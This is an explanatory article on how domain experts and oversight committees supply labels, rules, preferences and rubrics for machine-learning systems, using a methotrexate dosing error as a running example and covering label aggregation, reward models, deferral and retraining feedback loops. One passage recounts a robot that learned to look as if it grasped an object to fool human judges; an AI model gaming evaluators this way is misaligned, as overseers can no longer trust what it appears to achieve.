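# Pharmacists, compliance officers and ethics boards as sources of feedback for machine-learning systems

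## Experts and committees in a machine-learning pipeline

In machine learning, a program called a model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Some models are used in hospitals and banks, where law or professional custom reserves certain decisions for qualified people. Developers use those people's past decisions as examples for the model, and the institutions rely on the same people to catch its mistakes. Committees decide whether a system may run and under what rules.

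Engineers call such arrangements "human-in-the-loop". Andersen and Maalej (2023) catalogued ten common designs in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*. Together, the designs involve people at stages from the first data collection to the daily running of the finished system. In this pipeline, a team collects data and experts label it (a label is the answer attached to an example, such as "this order is wrong"). The team then trains a model on the labelled examples and tests it, and somebody approves the result. Staff use the system while somebody monitors it, and the team retrains it from time to time on newer cases.

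### What the experts produce

A hospital pharmacist reviews one order at a time, compares the prescription with the patient's record, and either approves it or asks for a change. The record of this decision is usually short. *Descriptive Analysis of Inpatient Pharmacist Interventions at a Tertiary Care Military Hospital*, a study of a Saudi hospital's records for 2022, used data that included the type of problem (the clinical types were dose, duplication and frequency), the ward, and whether the doctor had approved the change, disapproved it or not yet answered.

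When software flags a payment that looks like money laundering, a bank's compliance officer has a legal duty to decide whether the bank must report it to the authorities. According to FinCEN (2025), the US agency that collects the reports, American institutions generally have 30 days to report after first detecting the facts, and they need not document a decision not to report. The European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024) requires firms to record the assessment whether or not they report, and they may not leave the final decision to an outside party, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026). A model needs harmless examples as well as suspicious ones for training, but an American bank may lawfully keep almost no record of why it judged a payment harmless.

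Ethics boards set rules for many cases, veto some uses of data or software, and give opinions on hard cases brought to them, but they seldom decide on single orders or payments. A model cannot learn from these rules, vetoes or opinions until somebody translates them into examples or code. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, an essay on governing algorithms, traces the difficulty to a divide between professions, in which ethicists and legal scholars are skilled at spotting moral hazards but cannot always state their expectations in a form that engineers can apply. A programmer can enforce "every daily order for this drug needs a cancer diagnosis" much more easily than "respect the patient's autonomy".

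### A methotrexate order

Methotrexate treats some cancers and, at low doses, rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and Crohn's disease. Patients without cancer take it once a week. Few drugs follow a weekly schedule, so patients and professionals easily mistake methotrexate for a daily drug, and the resulting overdose can kill. Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach (2023), in *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, surveyed Swiss pharmacies and found that 35% of responding community pharmacists and 48% of responding hospital pharmacists had encountered such an error. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* describes a patient who took 15 mg, a standard weekly amount, on five consecutive days and developed mouth inflammation and blistering skin.

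Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 15 mg a week for rheumatoid arthritis but enters 15 mg a day. The hospital's software gives the order a low risk score. A pharmacist notices the frequency, calls the doctor and changes the order to weekly.

That change stops an error now and leaves data that may alter the software later. Rahwan similarly distinguishes putting a person in the loop to improve a system from putting one there to regulate it. In his account, the regulating human corrects the machine's misbehaviour and is someone others can hold accountable. The improving function can be called feedback and the regulating function authority, and people often exercise one without the other. Someone who marks an email as spam gives the filter feedback but has no authority over it. A pharmacist who settles the methotrexate order by telephone and records only the new dose protects the patient but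 gives the software no feedback. A board's veto likewise stops a use of the system without supplying an example of a right answer.

### From hospital records to a tested model

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the whole pipeline at a large South Korean teaching hospital. The system flags questionable orders for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. First, the hospital's institutional review board, which vets research on people, approved the use of de-identified records and waived patients' consent. The two hospitals that later tested the system each obtained their own approval. Deciding whether the finished alerts are safe to rely on is separate from a review board's ruling on the use of the data.

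At this early stage, pharmacists can point out which facts the data must contain. For methotrexate, the diagnosis is essential because without it no model can tell a dangerous daily order from proper cancer treatment. It is often hard to tell which diagnosis a drug was ordered for. Jeong and colleagues had to infer why each patient was taking an anticoagulant from the recorded diagnoses and the department that ordered it. In a later check, the inference matched the documented reason in 252 of 284 orders.

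Labelling took the team little extra work because pharmacists at the hospital already reviewed every medication order and recorded a structured reason for each intervention. Of 75,200 anticoagulant orders in 2020, 812 (1.1%) led to an intervention that the team counted as a sign of error. Such labels are weak because every other order counts as correct, including any mistake that a busy pharmacist missed. When at least two pharmacists independently reviewed 466 orders at the same hospital in 2024, they found 12 errors, or 2.6%. This is only a hint that the older labels missed some errors, because 12 cases are few and prescribing may have changed in four years.

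Other teams collect labels on purpose. In *Supervised Machine Learning to Identify Hospital Inpatients Needing a Change*, infection specialists at a London hospital spent two years sorting their advice on antibiotics into "stop", "change" and "continue", which gave the developers 2,625 labels.

The methotrexate change would make a clear label because the doctor accepted it, but many proposals are not accepted. *Description and process evaluation of pharmacists' interventions* reports a trial in which pharmacists proposed new dosage instructions for methotrexate or amiodarone, a heart drug, in 104 cases and succeeded in 67. A developer who labels the other 37 orders has to choose between the pharmacist's judgment that they were errors and the doctor's judgment that they were correct.

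Doctors produce data of their own when they override an alert. This would have happened if the software had flagged the daily methotrexate order and the doctor had kept it anyway. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating an override as a preference, meaning a judgment that one action is better than another, and distinguish five causes of overrides. The company behind the proposal has yet to publish tests of it.

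- The doctor knows of a cancer diagnosis that is missing from the record. The software needs more information about the patient.
- The doctor has the same information as the software and disagrees. Only here should the override directly change the model's view of what a good order is.
- The doctor agrees but has no time to deal with it during the visit. Developers should discard the example.
- A hospital protocol requires the daily schedule. The software needs to take account of the protocol.
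- The doctor lacks the skill or confidence to do what the software advises. The override is then evidence about the doctor.

All five look the same in the log. Singh and colleagues propose inferring the cause from each clinician's pattern of decisions, but it is not yet clear how well that works.

Experts can contribute rules as well as labels during training. Jeong and colleagues wrote rules from official drug information and ran them beside the learned model. An order that broke a rule received a risk of 1, and every other order received the model's estimate of the probability that a pharmacist would intervene. Combining the two is sensible when an error is known and rare. If about 1% of orders are wrong, a model that passes every order is about 99% accurate, so a model can score well and still miss the daily methotrexate order, which a one-line rule would catch. Where labels are scarce,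 a team can also ask experts to label only the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, a design that Andersen and Maalej list as active learning.

In testing, experts supply the reference standard, the set of answers that the testers treat as correct. Jeong and colleagues had two pharmacists judge every alert independently and settle disagreements by discussion. A training session beforehand was meant to give all three hospitals the same criteria, but it did not fully succeed. Pharmacists at the home hospital called 76 of 88 alerts useful, although only 12 required an intervention. At one of the outside hospitals, they called 82 of 310 useful, exactly the number of orders there that contained an error. The outside pharmacists seem to have counted an alert as useful only when it led to a change, while those at the home hospital also counted alerts that prompted a worthwhile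 second look.

Experts can also attack the model. Andersen and Maalej describe a design in which people construct inputs to fool it and then add training examples to correct the weaknesses they find. Brühwiler and colleagues' questionnaire contains a good candidate, a methotrexate refill with the dosage "2-0-0-0", Swiss shorthand for two tablets every morning. The dosage should have been two tablets once a week. A model that has only seen daily dosing written as "daily" might well miss the error.

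### Approval and use

An oversight committee, which sets rules and grants approvals without reviewing every case, now has to decide whether to release the system and how much checking to keep. It can base the decision on a target set in advance. The London team had set a minimum of 0.75 for its model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs a change above one who does not, but the model reached 0.70. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a company design tested only in a small pilot, proposes releasing a system in stages. A person first reviews every output, later approves outputs before they take effect, and finally steps in only for exceptions. Each move to the next stage requires a low and falling rate of corrections and the recorded consent of a named person. If quality drops, the system automatically returns to an earlier stage.

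The committee also chooses the threshold at which a risk score becomes an alert. If the methotrexate order scored 0.2 and the threshold was 0.3, no alert would have appeared. After learning of the case, the committee could lower the threshold to 0.2, but pharmacists would then see more alerts about every drug, most of them for harmless orders. Jeong and colleagues' system already raised about seven alerts for each intervention at its home hospital.

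A rule aimed only at this error is cheaper, and methotrexate has a long history of such rules. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* recounts that a patient's death from accidental daily doses led to a National Health Service inquiry in England in 2000, which made 28 recommendations, and that a national safety alert followed in 2006. In the United States, the non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) advises hospitals in *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024) to make weekly dosing the default and to have the ordering software refuse a daily order until the prescriber confirms a suitable cancer diagnosis. ISMP's separate advice to community pharmacies includes a similar check and suggests a cash register that stops the sale until a pharmacist responds, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *targeted medication safety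 best practices for community pharmacy*. Many pharmacies lack such checks. In the Swiss survey, 65 of 68 community pharmacies and 24 of 34 hospital pharmacies had no alert for a daily dose.

Once the system is in use, what human review can achieve depends on when it happens. Review before the action is the strictest form. The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from a body that accredits American hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review all orders, with limited exceptions such as emergencies, and rules out automatic approval for whole classes of drugs. Some hospitals elsewhere let software do much more, as *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* shows. The software it describes releases or blocks most orders itself and sends about 4% to pharmacists, which is still more than 7,000 a month. A pharmacist would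 see the methotrexate order under the American rule whatever its score, but under the Chinese arrangement only if the software classed it as complex. If the software released an order by mistake, there would be no correction for anyone to learn from.

Reviewing an action afterwards suits places without a pharmacist on duty. According to the Joint Commission's *Effectively Managing Medications*, another qualified professional reviews orders while the pharmacy is closed, and a pharmacist reviews all of them when it reopens. The pharmacist's review comes too late if an injection has already caused harm. It may be soon enough for methotrexate, because the damage builds up over repeated doses and the patient would have taken only one or two tablets by the next morning.

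### Monitoring and retraining

Supervising the system as a whole involves examining rates and patterns instead of single orders. ISMP suggests that pharmacies periodically audit all the daily methotrexate orders they have dispensed, to confirm that each patient had a cancer diagnosis or that someone clarified the order. Such an audit checks the pharmacist as much as the software. It also guards against misreading the simplest statistic, the share of outputs that reviewers correct. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean that the system is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend seeded checks, in which the reviewer unknowingly receives test cases.

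Singh and colleagues observe that once a model has learned to withhold a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so the model gets no feedback that would correct a mistake. Rules have a similar effect. If the software blocks daily methotrexate orders at entry, later records will contain hardly any, and a model retrained on them will have few examples of the error to learn from. If a committee then removed the rule because the model seemed reliable, the committee's data could not reveal the risk that the model would miss these orders.

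Retraining feeds the experts' corrections back into the model, but there may be faster ways to use them. In Jeong and colleagues' pilot, pharmacists reviewed 435 further orders and found 9 errors, very few compared with the 812 in the training data. The pilot also exposed outdated laboratory results and miscalculated treatment lengths, and the team revised nine rules and added six. In Weber and Taneja's design, the system uses recent corrections immediately when it produces new outputs, but updates the model only after many corrections have accumulated.

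The methotrexate overdose is an easy case because more than 90% of the Swiss pharmacists rated its potential harm as serious or severe, and hardly any would leave the order unchanged. For most other judgments, the value of experts and committees depends on whether experts agree on the same case, whether training on their judgments improves models, and whether reviewers catch the errors of a system that is usually right. One of these can be true without the others. For example, pharmacists might agree perfectly because they share a mistaken habit, and a model trained on their judgments would then repeat the mistake without anyone being inclined to object.

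## Theory: turning expert judgments into training data

Most training methods need one target for each example, but experts who judge the same example may disagree. Developers therefore choose a rule for combining the experts' judgments, and two teams that collect identical judgments can end up with different models if they use different rules.

### Combining reviewers' answers

The simplest rule for combining expert judgments is a majority vote. For example, three pharmacists review an order, and the developer records the answer that at least two of them gave. The vote uses no information about the reviewers, so a specialist's answer counts the same as a trainee's. It also doesn't record whether the reviewers were unanimous or split.

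In adjudication, reviewers settle a disagreement by discussion or pass it to another reviewer. Discussion can bring out a fact that one reviewer overlooked, such as a cancer diagnosis in an old letter. But discussion takes more expert time, and the most senior person may prevail for reasons unrelated to the order under review. Unless the team keeps the original answers, nobody can later tell which labels were contested.

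A team can also keep the label as a distribution. If one pharmacist in three calls an order wrong, the target becomes 1/3 instead of 0. Training then typically penalises the model by −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), where q is the target and p is the model's estimate. This penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the model learns to give middling scores to the kinds of order that divide reviewers. This suits questions of judgment, such as whether a slight bleeding risk justifies a phone call. On a question with a right answer, however, the share of votes can be a poor estimate of the probability that the order is wrong, because some reviewers make more mistakes than others.

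*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed this problem for patient records. Its model assumes that every item has one true answer, that each reviewer has fixed error rates, which may differ between kinds of item, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent of each other given the true answer. The probability that an order is wrong is then proportional to the share of all orders that are wrong, multiplied by the probability of each reviewer's answer if the order is wrong.

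Suppose 10% of orders are wrong. One reviewer flags 90% of wrong orders (a sensitivity of 0.9) and passes 95% of correct ones (a specificity of 0.95). Two others each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The first reviewer says of one order that it is "wrong", and the other two say it is "fine".

- If the order is wrong, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144.
- If the order is fine, the product is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0365.

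The probability of an error is the first number divided by the sum of both, or about 28%. That is nearly three times the rate among all orders, even though the majority said "fine". "Fine" is still more likely to be right, but a hospital that regards a missed overdose as far worse than an unnecessary call would want someone to check the order again. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) includes a worked case in which the majority is probably wrong. Two of three annotators choose a category that has only an 11% probability of being right, because the category is uncommon and both of them often choose it by mistake.

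Usually nobody knows the error rates in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate them from the answers alone by alternating two steps. A program starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and calculates the probability of each possible answer for every item. It then treats those probabilities as correct and uses them to recalculate each reviewer's error rates and the overall share of wrong orders. The program repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

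The result differs from weighting each reviewer's vote by accuracy. A pharmacist who flags far too many orders has low accuracy, but a "fine" from that pharmacist is strong evidence that the order is correct. Passonneau and Carpenter show that an annotator whose answers are unrelated to the truth has no effect on the calculation, even one who usually gives the most common answer.

Estimating error rates this way takes at least three reviewers per item, unless the team adds information from elsewhere. Two reviewers answering yes or no can produce four patterns of answers, which give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each reviewer and the share of wrong orders). Three reviewers give seven proportions for seven unknowns. But a mirror-image solution, in which every reviewer is usually wrong, fits the data equally well, so the team must assume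 that most reviewers do better than chance.

Extra information can come from cases with trusted answers or from an assumption. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting error rates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a data set of labelled videos, had no track record for its in-house experts, so it used a strong prior that they were accurate, equivalent to 50 earlier answers. A hospital that did the same for its senior pharmacists would be assuming their accuracy instead of measuring it.

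Weak prior assumptions about accuracy help when reviewers have judged only a few cases. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) give every rater a default prior equivalent to about eight earlier answers, 60% of them correct. Without a prior, estimated error rates are often exactly 0% or 100%, which is rarely plausible. Their software also includes a hierarchical version, in which each rater's estimate also draws on the other raters' data.

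The weakest assumption for professional reviewers is that they err independently. Suppose the third reviewer in the example copied the answer from the second one's note. The two "fine" answers then count as one, and the probability of an error is 47% instead of 28%. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, makes a similar correction. It labels each slide from several views but counts the labels as a single observation, because one observer produces them all.

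That correction works only if the developer knows which answers depend on each other. Colleagues who trained at the same hospital may share a mistaken habit that nobody has noticed. If most reviewers make the same mistake, the Dawid–Skene procedure treats the mistake as the correct answer and raises the estimated error rate of the one reviewer who is right. Adding reviewers from the same department would only raise the probability it assigns to the wrong answer. To discover the problem, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory result or the judgment of a reviewer from elsewhere.

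### Preferences and the Borda count

Many outputs have no single right label. Two explanations of a dosing schedule may both be accurate, yet a pharmacist may find one clearer. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two outputs they prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps: people compare outputs, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, and the developer then trains the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

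The usual way to fit the reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each output a score s:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Raters choose A half the time when its score equals the other option's, and about 73% of the time when its score is one point higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale, but raters often disagree for a reason that the data do not record, such as where they work. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such reasons hidden context and proves that, when it is present, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options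 is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose an order for an anticoagulant arrives without a recent kidney test. A system could hold the order until the result is in (A), release one dose and request the test (B), or release the whole order (C). Sixty percent of the pharmacists who compare these options work in an outpatient clinic and rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% work in an emergency department, where delay is dangerous, and rank B first, C second and A third.

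| Option | Wins against | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 60%, C 60% | 60% |
| B | A 40%, C 100% | 70% |
| C | A 40%, B 0% | 20% |

A wins every majority vote, but B gets the highest score because it has more wins in total. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. In this example, the fitted formula predicts that raters prefer B to A about 58% of the time, although only 40% of them do.

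B may well be a sensible compromise, since no rater ranks it last, but nobody decided to compromise. If the developer had left out C, which no rater puts first, A would have scored higher than B. The choice of which outputs to show raters can change the winner even if every rater's opinion stays the same.

Raters can also exploit this. If the clinic pharmacists falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known property of the Borda count. The incentive matters more with a small panel of professionals who know how the system will be used than with thousands of anonymous raters.

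Comparisons also omit how much is at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant lose far more when it is left out than the others gain. A reward model fitted to such comparisons scores the grant information low, whereas averaging numerical ratings of benefit would favour it. A warning that matters greatly to a few patients could also score low if most raters found it tedious. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But when the hidden differences affect all options in the same random way, the fitted model ranks the options in order of average benefit.

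Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each output instead of one number. They tested it on a public data set in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and they trained the reward model without labels showing which criterion applied. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. When they scored each reply by the low end of its range, that rate fell to 13% with the better variant of the method. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

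If the developer knows each rater's group, they can address the disagreement more directly by fitting separate scores for each group. A clinic model would rank A first and an emergency model would rank B first, and the system could use whichever fits the ward. If the groups are unknown, a statistical program can try to infer them by finding raters who make similar choices. Small groups supply few comparisons, so a compromise like Pullin and colleagues' hierarchical model, in which groups share information, is often better than fully separate models. When one rule must cover everybody, separate scores don't settle whose judgment counts, and that decision belongs more to an oversight committee than to a fitting procedure.

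### Rubric scores as a reward

Experts can also write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. Each criterion carries points, and an answer's reward is the points it earned divided by the points available. During training, the model produces several answers to the same question, each is scored against the rubric, and high-scoring answers become more likely. An hour that a pharmacist spends writing a rubric can thus influence the scores of thousands of answers.

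Experts should choose a rubric's weights as carefully as its criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about methotrexate gives 6 points for stating that the dose is weekly and 2 points each for five lesser matters, such as mentioning folic acid. An answer that covers the five lesser matters but omits the weekly schedule earns 10 of 16 points, while an answer that states only the schedule earns 6. Training on this reward would favour the dangerous answer. The rubric could instead give zero points to any answer that omits the schedule.

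Some rewards depend only on whether a model's answer agrees with a reference answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out that changing the reference answer is then equivalent to changing the model's goal. Its experiment trains two copies of one language model on medical calculations, rewarding one for matching a benchmark's original answers and the other for matching answers that the researchers recomputed. The training conditions are otherwise identical, so any consistent difference between the copies can be attributed to the reference answers.

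Experts cannot score every answer that training produces, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, apply the rubric. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), several teams have trained clinical models on a judge's scores and reported gains on benchmarks. But none ran a prospective comparison that isolated the effect of replacing clinicians' labels with the judge's and used clinical measures independent of the judge. The paper proposes such a comparison for cases where a developer claims that the replacement is harmless. It would train two models on the same cases, with the same method and number of labels, and vary only the source of the labels.

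Reward models and rubrics both reward what an evaluator approves of, which can differ from what is good. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The robot learned to place its hand between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object. Similarly, a wrong written answer can satisfy a pharmacist who cannot check it against the patient's record.

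### Learning to defer

A system can choose which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert, rather than having experts judge whatever cases come along. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of this idea. In the earlier one, rejection learning, a model declines cases without regard to who will receive them. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, the choice also depends on how the expert tends to decide.

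With several experts, the system estimates how likely it and each expert are to be right on each case. It subtracts a penalty for time from each expert's estimate, then assigns the case to whichever has the highest score. Suppose 80% of orders are routine and 20% are for cancer drugs. The model is right on 98% of routine orders and 80% of cancer orders, a general pharmacist on 95% and 85%, and a cancer pharmacist on 97% of cancer orders. The model alone is right 94.4% of the time. Passing the cancer orders to the general pharmacist raises overall accuracy to 95.4%, and passing them to the cancer pharmacist instead raises it to 97.8%. Sending routine orders to the general pharmacist would lower accuracy and use up most of the pharmacist's day.

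The method depends on knowing each expert's accuracy on each kind of case, which requires reference answers and many past decisions per expert. Accuracy may also change once the system is running, because a specialist who receives only difficult orders, and more of them, may work differently. Another limitation, which Adam and colleagues raise, is that learning to defer picks out cases the model may get wrong in either direction, whereas in some settings only one kind of error does lasting damage to future data.

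Deferral also cuts off feedback, as any release without review does, because experts' answers arrive only for the cases that the system passed on.

### Selective labels

Data of this kind have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases that earlier decisions allowed to proceed. When a pharmacist changes a daily methotrexate order to a weekly one, nobody finds out what the daily order would have done, so the record doesn't show whether the change prevented a death or was unnecessary.

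In banks, the missing judgments are mostly about payments that software did not flag, because investigators look mainly at the flagged ones. Suppose the software flags 100 of 10,000 payments, investigators find 20 of those suspicious, and 50 of the unflagged payments are money laundering. A developer who treats unflagged payments as harmless trains the next model on 50 wrong labels. A test on the same records would show that the software caught all 20 known cases, when it had caught 20 of 70.

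Leaving out the unknown cases does not solve the problem. Pharmacists let some unusual orders through because they know something that the record omits, perhaps from a conversation with the doctor. The orders they release are therefore safer than the ones they stop, even where the recorded facts are identical. A model trained only on released orders would underestimate the danger of the stopped ones.

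The same difficulty affects monitoring. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) considers models that predict a complication doctors can prevent. Doctors treat the patients with high predicted risk, and the treatment changes the outcome the model was predicting. One simple response is to monitor only untreated patients. This can work if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features have the same underlying risk, or if the difference in risk stays constant over time, but a hospital can seldom be sure that either condition holds.

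### The retraining loop

Reviewed output often becomes training data for the next version of a model. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 60 of those errors and change nothing else. The final record agrees with the model in 940 cases, so agreement is 94%, but the model's true accuracy is 90%. The remaining 40 errors, 4% of all cases, enter the training data as wrong labels that a professional appears to have confirmed.

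| Errors that reviewers correct | Agreement with the model | True accuracy of the model | Wrong labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 60% | 94% | 90% | 4% |
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 8% |
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Reviewers agree with the machine more often when they put in less effort, so Weber and Taneja distrust a low correction rate. The cases in the lower rows could well occur, since experiments have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine.

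Retraining on these records can improve the model. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors, 96% of the returned labels are right, compared with 90% of the model's own, and a new model that reproduced them exactly would be equally accurate. If reviewers again caught 60% of the errors, the next labels would be better still. Much depends on which errors they miss. Scattered oversights partly cancel out in a large data set, but if reviewers always overlook one kind of error, such as the "2-0-0-0" methotrexate refill, they confirm it again in every round. A new model that had learned the error would also score perfectly on a test set drawn from the same records.

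*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) presents a general theory of models that retrain partly on their own output. It finds that consistent calibration, in which a model's outputs occur at the same rates as in the data, limits the growth of bias and helps keep the loop stable. Suppose pharmacists choose one of two acceptable doses in 60% of similar cases, but a model recommends that more common dose every time. If most pharmacists accept the recommendation, the next data set will show far more agreement on that dose than pharmacists had when choosing for themselves.

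### Simulations with hospital records

In 2020, Adam and colleagues simulated retraining loops with real data from about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, in which roughly 10% of the patients died. They regularly updated models that predicted death. In the simulation, if a model predicted death for a patient who would have survived and the clinician accepted the prediction, the patient received comfort care instead of treatment and died, and the record showed a death. The researchers assumed that wrongly predicting survival left the record unchanged, because the patient would die despite treatment.

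A model updated every year did better than one never updated when there was no feedback loop, but worse when clinicians accepted every prediction. In one test, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed steady while its false positive rate, the share of would-be survivors predicted to die, kept rising. The loop had raised patients' scores without much changing their order, so more survivors crossed the threshold for predicting death. The rate rose much more slowly when clinicians only partly trusted the model. Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst schedules, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in a hospital's records.

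A second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined what a developer can control. It mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm is recorded as a death. Complex neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when false alarms were common, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developer kept all the old data, but more if old data dropped out.

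The same study has an encouraging result for human review. One model started with a 20% false positive rate and had half of its errors corrected at random. Another started at 10% and had none corrected. Both initially returned about the same number of wrong labels, but the corrected model held up much better. Raising a threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random corrections also remove some high-confidence ones. However, real reviewers do not correct at random and may be least likely to question a confident prediction.

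In both studies, wrong predictions damage the data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated how correct predictions can damage it too. If a model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die and doctors step in and save the patient, the record pairs dangerous symptoms with survival. A model retrained on such records underestimates the danger of those symptoms.

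The study used data from 130,000 intensive care patients in two hospital systems. The researchers varied the share of correct alarms that led doctors to prevent the outcome from 0% to 75%. Depending on the scenario, they also assumed that doctors neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had either wrongly or rightly classed as safe. After each update, they reset the threshold so that the model still caught 90% of deaths, so any damage appeared mainly as extra false alarms.

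In the first scenario, a model for predicting death was retrained on data from its own use. When 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, one retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity varied widely between periods, so its average over all rounds is a steadier measure. That average fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct alarms were effective, and to 0.41 when 50% were, so most of the drop occurred even at the lowest level.

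In a second scenario, hospitals first used a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death, and developers later trained a new model to predict death. When half of the correct kidney alarms were effective, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data became survivals, and its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A system that somebody else installed can therefore alter a developer's training data. In the third scenario, both models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. When doctors acted on 75% of correct predictions, more than a quarter of each model's predictions became invalid. The later journal version reported similar losses, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

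Which of the two mechanisms applies depends on the label. A pharmacist's label "this order is wrong" describes the order as the doctor wrote it, so preventing the harm later cannot reverse the label. Vaid and colleagues accept that models of a patient's present state are immune to this reversal. The pharmacist's label is still exposed to the mechanism that Adam and colleagues studied, in which a person accepts the model's mistake and the mistake becomes the record. A model that predicts bleeding from an anticoagulant is exposed to both mechanisms.

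Evidence from a deployed system suggests smaller effects. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. Clinicians agreed with 30 alerts, disagreed with 34 and had already expected the other 36, so many alerts probably changed little. In a simulation based on these observations, each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time. These small losses make a sudden collapse seem less likely, but the 2020 simulation had shown that AUC can stay level while false alarms multiply.

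### Remedies and blind sampling

One remedy is to leave out the labels that the model may have influenced. In both studies by Adam and colleagues, the best simple method was to drop every new case that the model had predicted as positive. Trying to find only the wrong labels worked much less well. On credit data, no automatic method beat chance, because the wrong labels followed the model's own pattern and so looked plausible. In pharmacy, where only about 1% of orders are wrong, dropping every flagged order would discard most of the useful examples. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, removing patients whose care a prediction had changed helped only partly.

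Even that remedy requires a record of which predictions people acted on. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start keeping one immediately, because nobody can reconstruct it later. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging every entry that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when the tagged share passes a limit. The proposal has no known use in practice. Record software may not provide the necessary information, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance of their judgment.

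A tag shows that the model could have influenced a decision, but not what the clinician would have decided alone. To find that out, a reviewer can record a judgment on a small random sample of cases before seeing the model's output. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest asking again immediately after the reviewer sees the output, so that the difference measures the model's influence. The reviewer can then consider both their own judgment and the model's before acting, so no patient loses the protection of the software.

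The sample has to come from all cases, including those the software released without review, or it will repeat the gaps in the ordinary records. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* sets the same requirement for schemes in which clinicians label the hard cases and a model labels the rest. Developers can use the blind answers for training as well as testing. If reviewers sampled 2% of routine orders and all unusual ones, each sampled routine order should count 50 times, so that the data reflect the actual proportions of routine and unusual orders.

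A small sample can be enough to measure common errors. If a model is right in 90% of cases, 400 blind reviews would usually put its accuracy between 87% and 93%, which is enough to show that 94% agreement overstates its accuracy. Rare errors are much harder to measure. To estimate a 1% error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, a hospital would need about 6,100 reviews, and a particular mistake, such as daily methotrexate, might not occur in them at all.

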